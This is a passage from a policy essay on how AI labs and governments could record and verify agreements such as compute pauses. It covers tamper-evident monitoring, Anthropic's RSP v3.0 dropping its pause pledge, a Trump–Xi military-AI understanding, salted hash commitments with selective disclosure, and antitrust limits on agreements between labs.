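Simmons assumed that the instrument worked properly. This is a bigger assumption for a data centre, because Lab B could run an extra power cable around the meter, whereas a country can't route an explosion around a seismometer. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the design of any monitoring device, take random samples apart and use enclosures that reveal tampering. Lab B needs these inspections too, since Simmons also showed in the 1980s that a signature can carry a hidden message, so a signing unit from Lab A could leak Lab B's secrets in its signatures.

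Even a sound technical system may not overcome mistrust about who goes first. According to a 1985 study from the research institute SIPRI, the US considered promises to disarm without adequate control "empty gestures", while the Soviet Union considered verification without disarmament close to espionage. A lab might likewise refuse to admit inspectors until its rival had stopped training. The labs could avoid this by starting the training limit and the inspections on the same day.

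### A promise that its author can change

A company can also make a promise that nobody else signs. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the Responsible Scaling Policy it published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which says the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such a case.

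Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. An executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" in its announcement, and the company could change it without anyone else's consent.

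Anthropic publishes the old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy and marks most of the changes, so anyone can see what it promised on a given date. An outside timestamp would make this record harder to alter, but it wouldn't give a rival the right to enforce the promise. People also still disagree about what the promise meant. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, argues that the original policy was unconditional, because a policy that depended on rivals doing the same could have included that condition explicitly.

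Neither lab could change the terms of a countersigned agreement alone. The agreement could also make each lab's pause depend on the other's, which would answer the executive's objection if the labs could check that both had stopped. Companies may still want a way out, such as a right to withdraw with 90 days' notice, which would at least warn their rivals before the limit ended.

### An understanding with no published text

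Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government published a text containing this agreement. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention military decisions and reports only Xi's view that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control".

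In the same interview, Bessent first referred to the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and later as covering the launch of a "major military operation". A drone that chose a single target by itself might break the agreement under the first description but not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work more than a week after the meeting.

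If the US accused China of a breach in 2028, China could reply that Xi had never agreed to such a rule. A recording of the interview would prove what Bessent said, but it wouldn't prove that Xi had agreed. A one-page record signed by both governments would have prevented this argument, although they might not have been able to agree on its wording.

The United States and China left a better record after Xi's visit to Washington in September. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Each side wrote its own account, so neither is as good a record as a text that both signed, but readers can compare the two for contradictions.

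### Publishing only a hash

Labs may want to prove that they made an agreement by a certain date without revealing its terms. They could publish a hash of the text, but a short text is easy to guess. Suppose a competitor knows the standard wording of the compute pledge and needs only the limit and the end date. With 900 plausible limits and 1,100 plausible dates, there are 990,000 possible texts. A laptop that computes a million hashes a second could hash them all in about a second.

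The solution, as with the agents' authorisations, is to add random data, called a salt. For a text *m* and a secret 256-bit salt *r*, the labs publish the commitment

*C* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*)

The competitor would have to guess *r* as well, which is infeasible. The labs can later reveal *r* and *m* so that anyone can recompute *C*, but they can't substitute another text. Both labs must keep the salt, since without it they can't prove what the commitment contains. They should also sign *C* instead of the bare text if they plan to publish the signatures. Otherwise, the competitor could use the public key to test each guess against a signature.

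*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims about how a company trained a model, in which some details, such as the type of chip, appear only as hashes. There are few types of AI chip, so an unsalted hash of the type would hide almost nothing.

*Selective disclosure* lets a lab reveal one term and hide the rest. The labs make a separate commitment to each field, with its own salt, and sign the full list of commitments. To show a regulator the compute limit, Lab A reveals that field and its salt. The regulator recomputes the commitment and checks that it is on the signed list, but learns nothing about the other fields.

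Lab A could use this to mislead the regulator by revealing the limit but hiding a field that exempts its next model. The labs should put any exception to a rule in the same field as the rule, and leave all field names visible so that the regulator can ask about any fields whose contents are hidden.

### What competition law does to the record

A pause is also an agreement between competitors to hold back their products. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit many agreements that restrict competition, and EU fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. A countersigned pledge would be strong evidence against the labs, since neither could deny signing it, so their lawyers might advise them to write down as little as possible.

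Good intentions may not protect an agreement between labs from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers had to restrict competitive bidding to protect public safety. EU law is more flexible, because it exempts some agreements that bring technical progress and share the benefits with consumers. However, in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

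The antitrust risk depends on what the labs promise each other. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, and reports of AI safety incidents could follow the same model. Testing a rival's released model also seems fairly safe. A joint pause or any exchange of prices or release dates is much riskier.

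Labs that want a written agreement to pause should show the full text to the competition authorities before signing. In the US, they can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge the plan. They should keep prices out of the agreement, and each lab should send its compute figures to an auditor, who tells the other lab only whether the figures are within the limit. Keeping the agreement secret and publishing its hash would be a poor substitute, because the hash would prove that two competitors had made an agreement they wanted to hide from regulators.
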